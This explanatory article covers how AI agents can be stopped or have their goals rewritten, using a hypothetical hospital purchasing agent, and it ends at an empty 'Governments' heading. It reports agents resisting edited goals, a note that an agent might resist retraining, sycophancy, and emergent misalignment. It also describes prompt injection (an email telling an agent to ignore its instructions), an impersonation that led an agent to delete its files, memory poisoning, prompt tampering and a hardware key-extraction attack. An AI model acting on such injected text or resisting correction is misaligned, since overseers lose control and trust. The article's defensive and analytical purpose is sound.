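# Outside control of running AI agents through goal changes and emergency overrides

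## Running AI agents, their goals and the parties who can override them

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it act through tools, accounts and other services. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works through a task by carrying out a step, reading the result and picking the next step. It can continue for a long time with little supervision. Companies already use agents to write software, file expense claims and manage stock.

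The person who gives an agent its task is seldom the only one who can control it. The company that made the model can also stop the agent or change its goals. The firm that owns the servers, or a government acting through either company, can do the same in different ways. An *override* is any outside intervention that replaces what the agent would otherwise do.

In a hypothetical example, a group of six hospitals uses an AI agent to order its medicines. Every night the agent reads the pharmacies' stock levels, estimates what the wards will need, compares suppliers' prices and delivery dates, and places orders up to a spending limit. The group pays a developer to use the underlying model and rents servers from a cloud operator to run the agent.

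### The parts of a running agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and returns text. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, determine how it responds. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, calls the model "stateless", meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent remembers something only when the program around the model puts it back into the text that the model reads.

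That text usually opens with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything a user types. In the hospital case, the group's pharmacy department wrote the prompt, which lists the approved suppliers, the spending limit and the minimum stock of each drug. The text also includes stored memory, which consists of notes the program keeps from earlier work, for instance that a certain wholesaler delivers late in December. Anyone who can edit the prompt or the notes can change what the model reads at its next step. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) lists "memory poisoning" among the risks of agents, meaning changes to such lasting files that shape the agent's later behavior.

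Engineers call the surrounding program the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Its most important job is to turn the model's output into action. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The deployer first gives the model a list of operations and the required format for each one's inputs. To select an operation, the model returns a structured request, such as an order for 400 vials of heparin (a blood thinner) from a named supplier. If the program discards the request, no order is placed. Otherwise, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model returns something other than a request, normally a final answer.

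The customer's own application usually carries out requests, but Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers.

To act on the outside world, the program needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. The hospital agent's program holds keys to the suppliers' ordering systems. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that a model's text about resisting shutdown accomplishes nothing until a program executes it, and that program is conventional software. Somebody can revoke its credentials, close its accounts or cut its connection, whatever the model writes. Finally, both the model and the program need servers to run.

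An outsider can change a great deal about what an agent does by changing the program around the model, without touching the model itself. Liu cites a demonstration with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a set of coding exercises called HumanEval. The model solved 48.1% of the exercises when it answered in one go. With the same weights, but inside a program that let it work in repeated steps, it solved 95.1%, more than its successor GPT-4 managed in a single attempt.

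### The written goal and the learned goal

An agent's goal specification is the set of written instructions and settings that define what it should pursue and avoid. For the hospital agent, this includes the system prompt, the spending limit, the list of suppliers and any rules of conduct the developer has set for its models. The learned goal is what the agent actually pursues after training, which can differ from the specification.

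Suppose the specification reads "keep every ward supplied, at the lowest cost", and in every practice case during training the cheapest supplier delivered on time. An agent that learned to keep the wards supplied and an agent that learned to buy whatever is cheapest would have placed the same orders and received the same scores. Someone who read the specification would find nothing wrong with it, and the two agents' orders would differ only when the cheapest supplier fell behind, by which time the agent would be buying for real patients.

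The example is made up, but developers acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's public rules for its models, gives several reasons why the models do not yet fully follow those rules. Training lags behind revisions to the rules, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the wrong thing. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic also acknowledges, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, that training may leave a model with flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of them.

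Evidence from practice is harder to interpret. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month with a loss. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses could mean that the agent had learned to please whoever was talking to it, or that it aimed at profit and was bad at making one. The right remedy depends on which is true, because a clearer instruction may help an agent that misunderstood its task but do little for one whose training led it to pursue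 a different goal.

### The parties

Five parties matter in most deployments. The developer trains the model. The cloud operator owns the servers. The deployer, here the hospital group, sets the agent up and puts it to work, and the user, here a pharmacist, gives it particular tasks. A government usually has no connection to the agent and acts by giving orders to the others. In June 2026, for instance, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 from every customer. One person or organization can fill several of these roles. Some developers own data centers, and a lone programmer may be both deployer and user.

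Names for the parties vary between sources. Anthropic calls the deployer an "operator", and OpenAI calls it a "developer". Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers.

A principal is a party whose instructions the agent is meant to act on. Anthropic recognizes three kinds: itself, its operators and their users. It asks Claude to trust them roughly in that order, though users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove. OpenAI has a comparable "chain of command", in which higher-level instructions prevail in a conflict. Neither company names the cloud operator as a source of instructions, and governments enter Anthropic's scheme only indirectly, through laws and regulations that the company must obey. So a party can have great power over an agent without being one of its principals. For example,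 a cloud operator can switch off the machine an agent runs on without the model's agreement.

Perez argues that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it.

### Override and hijack

Attackers can use the same channels as these parties. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read while working. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an email that tells an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A dishonest wholesaler could try the same on the hospital agent with a line, buried in a product page, that names the wholesaler as the only approved source of insulin.

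An attacker can sometimes control an agent without hidden text, by impersonating its owner. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

A hijack and an override can look identical to the agent, down to the same words in the same file. The difference is whether the party making the change is entitled to make that particular change. Access alone does not confer that entitlement, so a technician at the cloud operator who rewrites the hospital's list of suppliers to favor a friend's company has hijacked the agent, even if he opened the file with his own password.

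Developers' documents alone cannot settle who holds authority over a running agent. Anthropic asks Claude to comply with a request to pause if it genuinely comes from the company, and warns that people may imitate the company to manipulate the model. Critics writing in Lawfare object that Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves ultimate authority with the company and gives little detail on the implications for developers and end users. A hospital group would have to check its contract and the law to find out whether its AI supplier may change its purchasing rules.

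### Stop and rewrite

Overrides come in two kinds. A stop pauses, restricts or ends the agent's activity without changing its goals. A mechanism for doing this is popularly called a "kill switch". A rewrite changes the agent's goal specification or its learned goals and lets it keep running.

A complete stop leaves the agent inactive but unchanged. It does nothing new in the hospitals' name, the staff soon notice that orders have ceased, and somebody can restart the same agent if the stop was a mistake. After a rewrite, the agent keeps running and still uses the hospitals' credentials and spends their money, but it pursues a goal somebody else has chosen. Its orders may look as routine as they did the day before.

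A partial stop can look like a rewrite because it can change the agent's behavior. If the cloud operator blocks the connection to one supplier, the agent may buy from another, but this is still a stop because the agent's goals have not changed. If the operator shuts the agent down and restarts it with new instructions, the operator has carried out a stop and then a rewrite. A good reason for the shutdown does not by itself justify the new instructions.

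In the hospital case each party could plausibly want either kind, with one exception.

| Party | Its hold on the agent | A stop it might want | A rewrite it might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and supplies the model | Suspend the model after finding a dangerous flaw | Make the agent more cautious about large purchases |
| Cloud operator | Owns the servers and disks | Shut down a machine that seems to be attacking others | Hardly any legitimate one, though the agent's files may sit on its disks |
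| Deployer (hospital group) | Writes the system prompt and holds the supplier accounts | Freeze spending while it checks a suspicious invoice | Put reliable delivery ahead of price |
| User (pharmacist) | Gives the agent its daily tasks | Hold a single order that looks wrong | Raise the minimum stock for one ward |
| Government | Gives orders to the other parties | Block purchases of a contaminated batch | Leave a scarce antibiotic for other regions |

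Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can do harm, even though a stop sounds safer than a goal change. Anthropic describes a pause as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, and that seems right for most chatbot conversations. But suppose the hospital agent has just cancelled a standing order for heparin with a wholesaler that keeps delivering late. If it is halted before it places the order elsewhere, six hospitals have no heparin on the way. If it is halted after sending the new order but before recording it, it buys the same vials again when it restarts. Liu lists repeated actions after an interruption among the practical failures of long-running agents. Perez observes that a halted system also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, each of which has to be closed in turn.

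Anthropic warns Claude against abandoning a task midway, comparing it to a surgeon who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. The warning is about a model that stops on its own, but an interruption can do just as much harm when someone else halts the model. A halted agent therefore needs a safe state, in which neither the system nor anything that depends on it causes further harm. For the hospitals, that would require at least a current list of open orders and a pharmacist who can place the next ones by hand.

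The hospital group, and anyone else who relies on such an agent, therefore has three questions. What can each outside party change while the agent is running? What would justify stopping the agent, and what more would it take to justify rewriting its goals? What keeps the power to intervene in an emergency limited once somebody holds it?

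## How a running agent's goals can be rewritten

An outside party can change an agent's goals by altering the text the model reads, the program around the model, or, at the deepest level, the model's internal calculations or weights. An edit to the text takes effect at the agent's next step and is easy to undo, while a change to the weights can unintentionally change other behavior. The party's options depend on what it owns and which accounts it controls.

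### The system prompt

The easiest way to rewrite a running agent's goals is to edit its system prompt. The program running the agent sends the prompt to the model at every call, so a new line takes effect at the next step, even halfway through a task. Restoring the old text ends the effect just as quickly, but it does not recall orders the agent has already sent. Users usually can't see the prompt, so they will notice an edit only if the agent's behavior changes visibly or the company publishes its prompts.

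In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that Gizmodo quoted, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI's review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised further checks on its employees. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to IT-Online. xAI had blamed an unauthorized change for a similar episode that February, The Decoder (2025) noted.

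If xAI's account is right, whoever edited the prompt had access to it but no authority to change it, so the edit was a hijack and not a legitimate override. People noticed it because Grok raised the subject where it was plainly irrelevant. A line in the hospital agent's prompt telling it to prefer one wholesaler whenever prices are close would be much harder to spot.

An edit can also have much larger effects than its wording suggests. On July 7, 2025, a software update restored obsolete instructions to Grok's input for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that its engineers found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions. One told Grok to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and another told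 it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". None of the lines xAI quoted mentioned Nazis, but they led Grok to repeat extremist views from the threads it was answering. xAI had published Grok's prompts, but this did not expose the problem because, as the blogger Simon Willison pointed out, the line about political correctness was missing from the published history.

### Memory and retrieved files

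A party can change the notes or documents that the program adds to the system prompt, without changing the prompt itself. The edit takes effect when the program next loads the file, which may be at the next step or months later. Its effect can be very narrow. For example, a false note about one wholesaler affects only the orders for which the program retrieves it. Undoing the edit requires restoring an older version of the file and searching for copies of the false note, because the agent may have repeated it in newer notes. A user who can open the memory can find the entry, but it will look like something the agent wrote.

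A goal stated elsewhere in an agent's input can compete with the one in its system prompt. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund whose goal was either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. In one test, the system prompt gave profit as the goal, and a user message right after it gave low emissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

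### Tool permissions and filters

The program's settings determine which operations the model may request and which requests the program refuses. A change to these settings takes effect at the next request, affects only the intended operations, and lasts until someone restores the old setting. Refused requests usually appear in the logs, so an attentive user can notice the change.

Most such changes are partial stops. If a filter blocked every order to a foreign supplier, the hospital agent would buy from domestic suppliers but still look for the lowest price, and might well find a domestic reseller of the same imported vials. Changing a setting rewrites the goal when the setting is part of the goal specification, as the list of approved suppliers is.

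### Routing to another model

The program also has a setting that specifies which model it calls. Whoever controls this setting can send the agent's next step to a different model, which replaces every learned disposition at once, and can switch back just as easily. The user may notice a change in tone or quality, or may notice nothing if the product keeps its name.

However, the new model still reads the old text and may copy the old behavior from it. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted away from the profit goal under a stream of news and messages that favored the environment. Other models then took over and were shown its record. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further, although both had kept to the profit goal when they ran the fund from the start.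 Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to their assigned goal. Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

### Activation steering

Steering intervenes in the model's calculation while it runs. A language model works in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, the activation. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to it:

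h → h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a direction associated with some trait, and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. The weights stay the same. The effect begins with the next piece of text the model writes and ends when somebody sets α to zero. Nothing appears in the prompt or the notes, so a user could detect steering only from the agent's behavior.

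Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known version, persona vectors, in 2025. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) explains how to obtain one. The researcher instructs the model to display a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user), and records its activations, then instructs it to avoid the trait and records them again. The vector v is the average activation in the first set of responses minus the average in the second. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the trait grew steadily stronger in tests as α increased. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers can also use the vector to watch for a trait without adding it.

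In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested persona vectors on three models whose weights anyone can download. Subtracting a vector while the models wrote their answers kept sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts) below 6%. The text stayed coherent except for one combination of model and trait, where the coherence score fell to 40%.

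They also tested a method that Chen and Arditi had recommended, in which engineers add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. This is meant to reduce how much training writes the trait into the weights. Training on examples of a trait had raised its expression to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest setting, the method reduced sycophancy to 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B, and hallucination never fell below 70%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, but the models' willingness to carry out harmful requests fell in some cases and rose in others. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering during training on the hallucination data cut the success rate of such requests from 72.3% to 4.4%. In Llama, steering against sycophancy raised it from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run.

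Activation steering usually changes behaviors other than the one it targets. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviors in three open models and found that steering one significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering one model to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough.

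Researchers disagree about how to predict such damage. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a finding that safety suffers more the closer a steering direction is to the model's direction for refusing requests. Ong and colleagues found no such link. They had more success estimating how a direction would spread through the model's later layers, a method that correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

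Steering seems poorly suited to giving an agent a particular job. Zeng and colleagues tried steering two models toward 53 traits, and exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy increased the most. Nine traits typical of agents, including "goal-oriented" and "autonomous", rose by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other, because both models already showed them strongly. A rule such as "buy only from domestic suppliers" is far more specific than any of these traits, and the results give little reason to think that steering could make an agent adopt it.

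### Fine-tuning, editing and replacing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two usual forms. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers show the model good responses and adjust its weights to make such responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, one or more reward signals rate them, and engineers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

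Engineers can also calculate a change to selected weights and make it directly, or replace the weights with another model's. In each case, the running agent changes when the operator loads the new weights onto the server. To undo the change, the operator needs a saved copy of the old weights. A common training shortcut called LoRA makes changes easier to undo, because it trains a small set of additional numbers that engineers can later remove. Users have no text to inspect, so they can judge a change only by the agent's behavior.

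On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, but had to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

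OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the behavior felt slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

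To repair the model, OpenAI first edited its system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look favorable.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can also change its behavior on very different subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or advocated eradicating humanity. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

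Training on incorrect answers can make a model broadly misaligned, even when the training data contains no bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each question. Training GPT-4o on any set of incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect.

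Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that the easiest way for it to reproduce bad advice is to play a character who would give it. The model would then take on that character's other habits too. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they call it the "toxic persona". Steering the original model toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Other researchers favor different explanations, and the question remains open.

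How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the model and the measure. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on bad advice and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

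Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data. For twelve of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. They scored each shift as

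Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of misaligned responses before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, half of the largest possible increase. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The results for the two extremes, Ministral and Qwen3.8, are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8's behavior barely shifted, perhaps because the model has an unusual design and the training method left one part of the calculation unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with model size, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found larger models more affected. The two studies used different measures and models, which may explain why their results differ.

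Most of these experiments trained models on deliberately harmful answers, so they do not show that teaching the hospital agent to buy from domestic suppliers would corrupt it. But if the training examples showed the agent turning down a cheaper foreign offer and telling the pharmacist that no such offer existed, the agent might learn to deceive pharmacists about other things.

Repairing the damage can be quick. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of Wang and colleagues' code-trained model to 0.1%, although some bad behaviors on a wider set of questions did not fully return to their original levels. Ordinary tests may also miss remaining damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies, including further training on good examples. Models that looked repaired in standard tests misbehaved as broadly as before when the input contained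 certain cues.

### The points of change compared

| Point of change | What it alters | When it takes effect | Precision | How to undo it | Can the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Next step | Exact wording, uncertain effect | Restore the old text | From behavior, or from a published prompt |
| Memory and files | Notes and documents the model reads | When the program next loads them | Can target a single fact | Restore an old version and find any copies | Yes, if the files are open to the user |
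| Permissions and filters | Operations the program will carry out | Next request | High | Restore the setting | Often, from refused requests |
| Routing | Which model the program calls | Next call | Low, since all learned behavior changes | Switch back | Perhaps, from tone or quality |
| Steering | Activations during the calculation | Next piece of text | Low, with many side effects | Set α to zero | Only from behavior |
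| Fine-tuning or direct editing | Some or all of the weights | When the operator loads the new weights | Varies, and effects can spread | Load the old weights or remove the addition | Only from behavior |
| Replacing the weights | The whole model | When the operator loads the new weights | Low | Load the old weights | Perhaps, from tone or quality |

### A rewrite of the hospital agent

Suppose the pharmacy department edits the agent's system prompt while the agent is running, replacing "buy at the lowest price" with "buy only from domestic suppliers". This replaces a goal with a constraint, so the agent no longer has any guidance on price. The new instruction also doesn't specify whether a domestic wholesaler that imports its heparin counts, or what to do about a drug that no domestic firm sells. An agent that followed the instruction literally would let the wards run out of that drug.

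The next difficulty is that orders already in progress may continue after the goal changes. Two days earlier, the agent ordered heparin from a foreign wholesaler, and it has a standing monthly order for saline with the same firm. Neither needs another decision, so both will go ahead unless the agent revisits them. Agents often fail to revisit earlier decisions. When the goal of Menon and colleagues' simulated fund changed from low emissions to profit, several models that had taken over from GPT-4o-mini invested each quarter's new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, even though the system prompt had explicitly told them to use the whole budget.

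Arike, Donoway and colleagues, who built the original simulation, score these failures separately in *Technical Report* (2025), counting buying the wrong stocks as drift through action and failing to sell the old ones as drift through inaction. In their tests on older models, drift grew with the time an agent had spent on the earlier goal. Canceling everything would be no better for the hospitals, since the foreign heparin may be the only heparin on its way to them.

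The agent may also be halfway through a purchase, with its own note that the foreign offer is the best one still in its context. Menon and colleagues tested a similar case. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited its original system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons at length before answering usually switched. The researchers did not tell the agent about the edit, and a message announcing it might have worked better.

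Old memory entries can keep influencing an agent toward its former goal. For example, an agent that was told to buy at the lowest price might have saved the note "for antibiotics, try the Rotterdam wholesaler first". A search for the word "price" would not find this note. Deleting the whole memory would remove it, but would also remove useful notes, such as one about late deliveries in December.

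Larger agents often hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are other running models with their own instructions. Suppose the hospital agent has a sub-agent that compares offers and returns the three cheapest, without ever reading the edited prompt. If all three offers come from abroad, the main agent may conclude that no domestic supplier exists. A second sub-agent that places urgent orders at night, with its own access to the suppliers' systems, would keep buying wherever the price is lowest.

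The pharmacy department would therefore do better to stop the agent before rewriting its goal. While the agent is halted, a pharmacist can decide which open orders to keep. Somebody also has to correct the notes and restart every sub-agent with the new rule. The rule should state whether it covers existing orders, what the agent may pay and whom to ask when no domestic supplier has the drug. Clear wording helps with some models, such as GPT-5-mini, which adhered fully to the fund's goal only when the prompt explicitly included the stocks it already held.

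### Why the learned goal may not follow

Even a complete edit of the specification does not change the model's weights. An agent that had learned in training to buy cheaply, rather than to apply whatever purchasing rule it reads, might respond to the new prompt by favoring domestic firms that resell the cheapest imports. The models that ignored the edited prompt in Menon and colleagues' test may not have had such a fixed preference, and may instead have missed the edit or followed the pattern of their own earlier decisions.

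Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it strengthens whatever the ratings reward, which may differ from the written goal. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which concerns more advanced systems, distinguishes the written specification from what the developers intend and from what training reinforces. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could end up with any of these as its goal, or with different goals in different situations, but says he is extremely uncertain. Present models already show a gap between written goals and the results of training. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but the training for its GPT-4o update produced it anyway. An agent might also resist retraining, which would widen the gap.

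### Testing a rewrite in advance

The hospital group could test a rewritten goal on a copy of the agent that reads real stock levels and offers but sends its orders to a dummy system. The copy should start with the running agent's memory and half-finished tasks, because the old goal survives in notes, records and sub-agents, and a fresh copy would miss much of the problems this causes. Testers can then count new purchases and old commitments separately, as Arike and colleagues did. They can also include a drug that no domestic supplier sells.

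A change to the weights calls for wider checks, including questions unrelated to purchasing, because a single score can miss changes in behavior. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions researchers use most often, and found that 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions but had become more discriminatory.

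Measurements inside the model may show where to look for misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic-persona signal rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward.

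An agent whose goals have been rewritten can pass every test and still misbehave when it meets a cue that nobody thought to test. A hospital group could limit the damage by starting with one hospital, where a pharmacist approves each of the agent's orders, and by keeping the old prompt, notes and weights ready to restore.

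## What cloud operators, developers and governments can each change

A party has technical reach over an agent if it can stop the agent or rewrite its goals. Contracts and law determine whether it also has the authority to do so. A court, for instance, may have the right to order an edit to the hospital agent's system prompt but no way to make the edit itself.

What cloud operators, developers and governments can each change depends on where each part of the agent runs. The hospital group's program runs on rented servers, but the model it calls may run on the developer's systems, on the same rented servers or on the hospitals' own machines.

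### The cloud operator

A cloud operator can shut down the machine that runs the hospital agent, block traffic between that machine and the suppliers, or suspend the hospital group's cloud account. It can do all of this without reading the agent's prompt or understanding the model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how governments could use this position. It proposed that firms renting out large amounts of computing power should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what their customers are doing and enforce rules against violators. Enforcement means restricting or ending a customer's access, which is a way to stop an agent. None of the four roles involves changing the goals of a customer's model. More recently, Perez proposed a legal power to order emergency interruptions at the infrastructure layer, and a duty to maintain the ability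 to stop an agent at every site where this is possible.

Microsoft used this kind of power in September 2025. The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. An operator can stop only what runs on its own machines, and the Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

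Rewriting an agent's goals is harder for a cloud operator, but sometimes possible. On an ordinary rented server, the agent's prompt, notes and supplier keys sit on the operator's disks. An administrator could copy a disk, find the right file, change a line in the prompt and restart the machine, but would have to guess how the model would respond to the new wording. If the model runs on the developer's systems, the operator can't change its weights. An operator that also hosts the model, as some cloud companies do, could send the agent's requests to a different model.

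Cloud contracts normally let an operator suspend a customer for abuse or unpaid bills, but not edit the instructions the customer gave its agent. An operator that edited them would usually be hijacking the agent.

### Isolated computing

Customers can also keep the operator out by technical means. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the customer's part of the memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the operator's software can read only scrambled data. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell hardware that can do this.

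The customer also needs to know that the right program is running. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in, a process called remote attestation. The hospital group's key server releases the key that unlocks the prompt, the notes and any weights stored on the machine only if the fingerprint matches the expected one. If an administrator had altered the program, the fingerprint would differ and the files would stay locked.

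This protects against most rewrites by the operator but not against stops, because the operator can still cut off the power, the network or the account. It can also make stops cruder, because an operator that cannot see inside the machine has less evidence of whether the agent is misbehaving and may have to shut down everything when blocking one tool would have been enough.

Confidential computing still leaves some ways to rewrite an agent's instructions. An operator could restore an old encrypted copy of the disk without being able to read it, which would bring back last month's purchasing rules unless the program checks for outdated copies. The fingerprint covers only what the hospital's engineers chose to include, and it doesn't cover a prompt that the program loads later from an unprotected database. An operator also has physical access to its machines. In October 2025, researchers from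 Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with a device attached to the memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Confidential computing therefore works better against a curious administrator or a remote intruder than against an operator determined to break in.

### The developer

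A developer has the most control over an agent when the agent calls a model on the developer's own systems. The developer can load new weights, add instructions, filter requests or send them to another model, and the hospital group may not notice. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached users this way. Choosing a fixed version of the model gives the hospital group some protection, but the developer still runs that version and can retire it.

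The developer can also refuse the agent's calls or suspend the hospital group's account. That would halt the agent's reasoning, but the program, its notes and its supplier keys would remain on the rented servers. The hospital group could connect a different model and carry on within hours.

The developer loses most of this control when it installs a fixed copy at the customer's site. The best public description of such an arrangement is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the order, Anthropic delivers Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work, to the Pentagon or its main contractor and cannot afterward access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type.

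The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

A developer can still influence a fixed copy through the training it did before delivery and through later versions. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it for use. The developer can propose a change, but the customer decides whether to install it. Whoever runs the machines has the power to stop the copy.

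A hospital group that wanted the same protection would need to check the software delivered with the model. If that software must renew a license over the internet, the developer can stop the agent by refusing the renewal. An automatic update channel would also let the developer rewrite the agent.

When a developer releases weights openly, anyone can download a copy and run it. The developer can publish a corrected version, take down the download page or sue someone who breaks the license, but the copies already in use keep working. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can do little more than warn people. The hospital group can fine-tune its own copy, which gives it more power to change the agent than it would have under either of the other arrangements. If it pays another company to host the open model, that company gains the control over the agent that the developer would have had.

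### Governments

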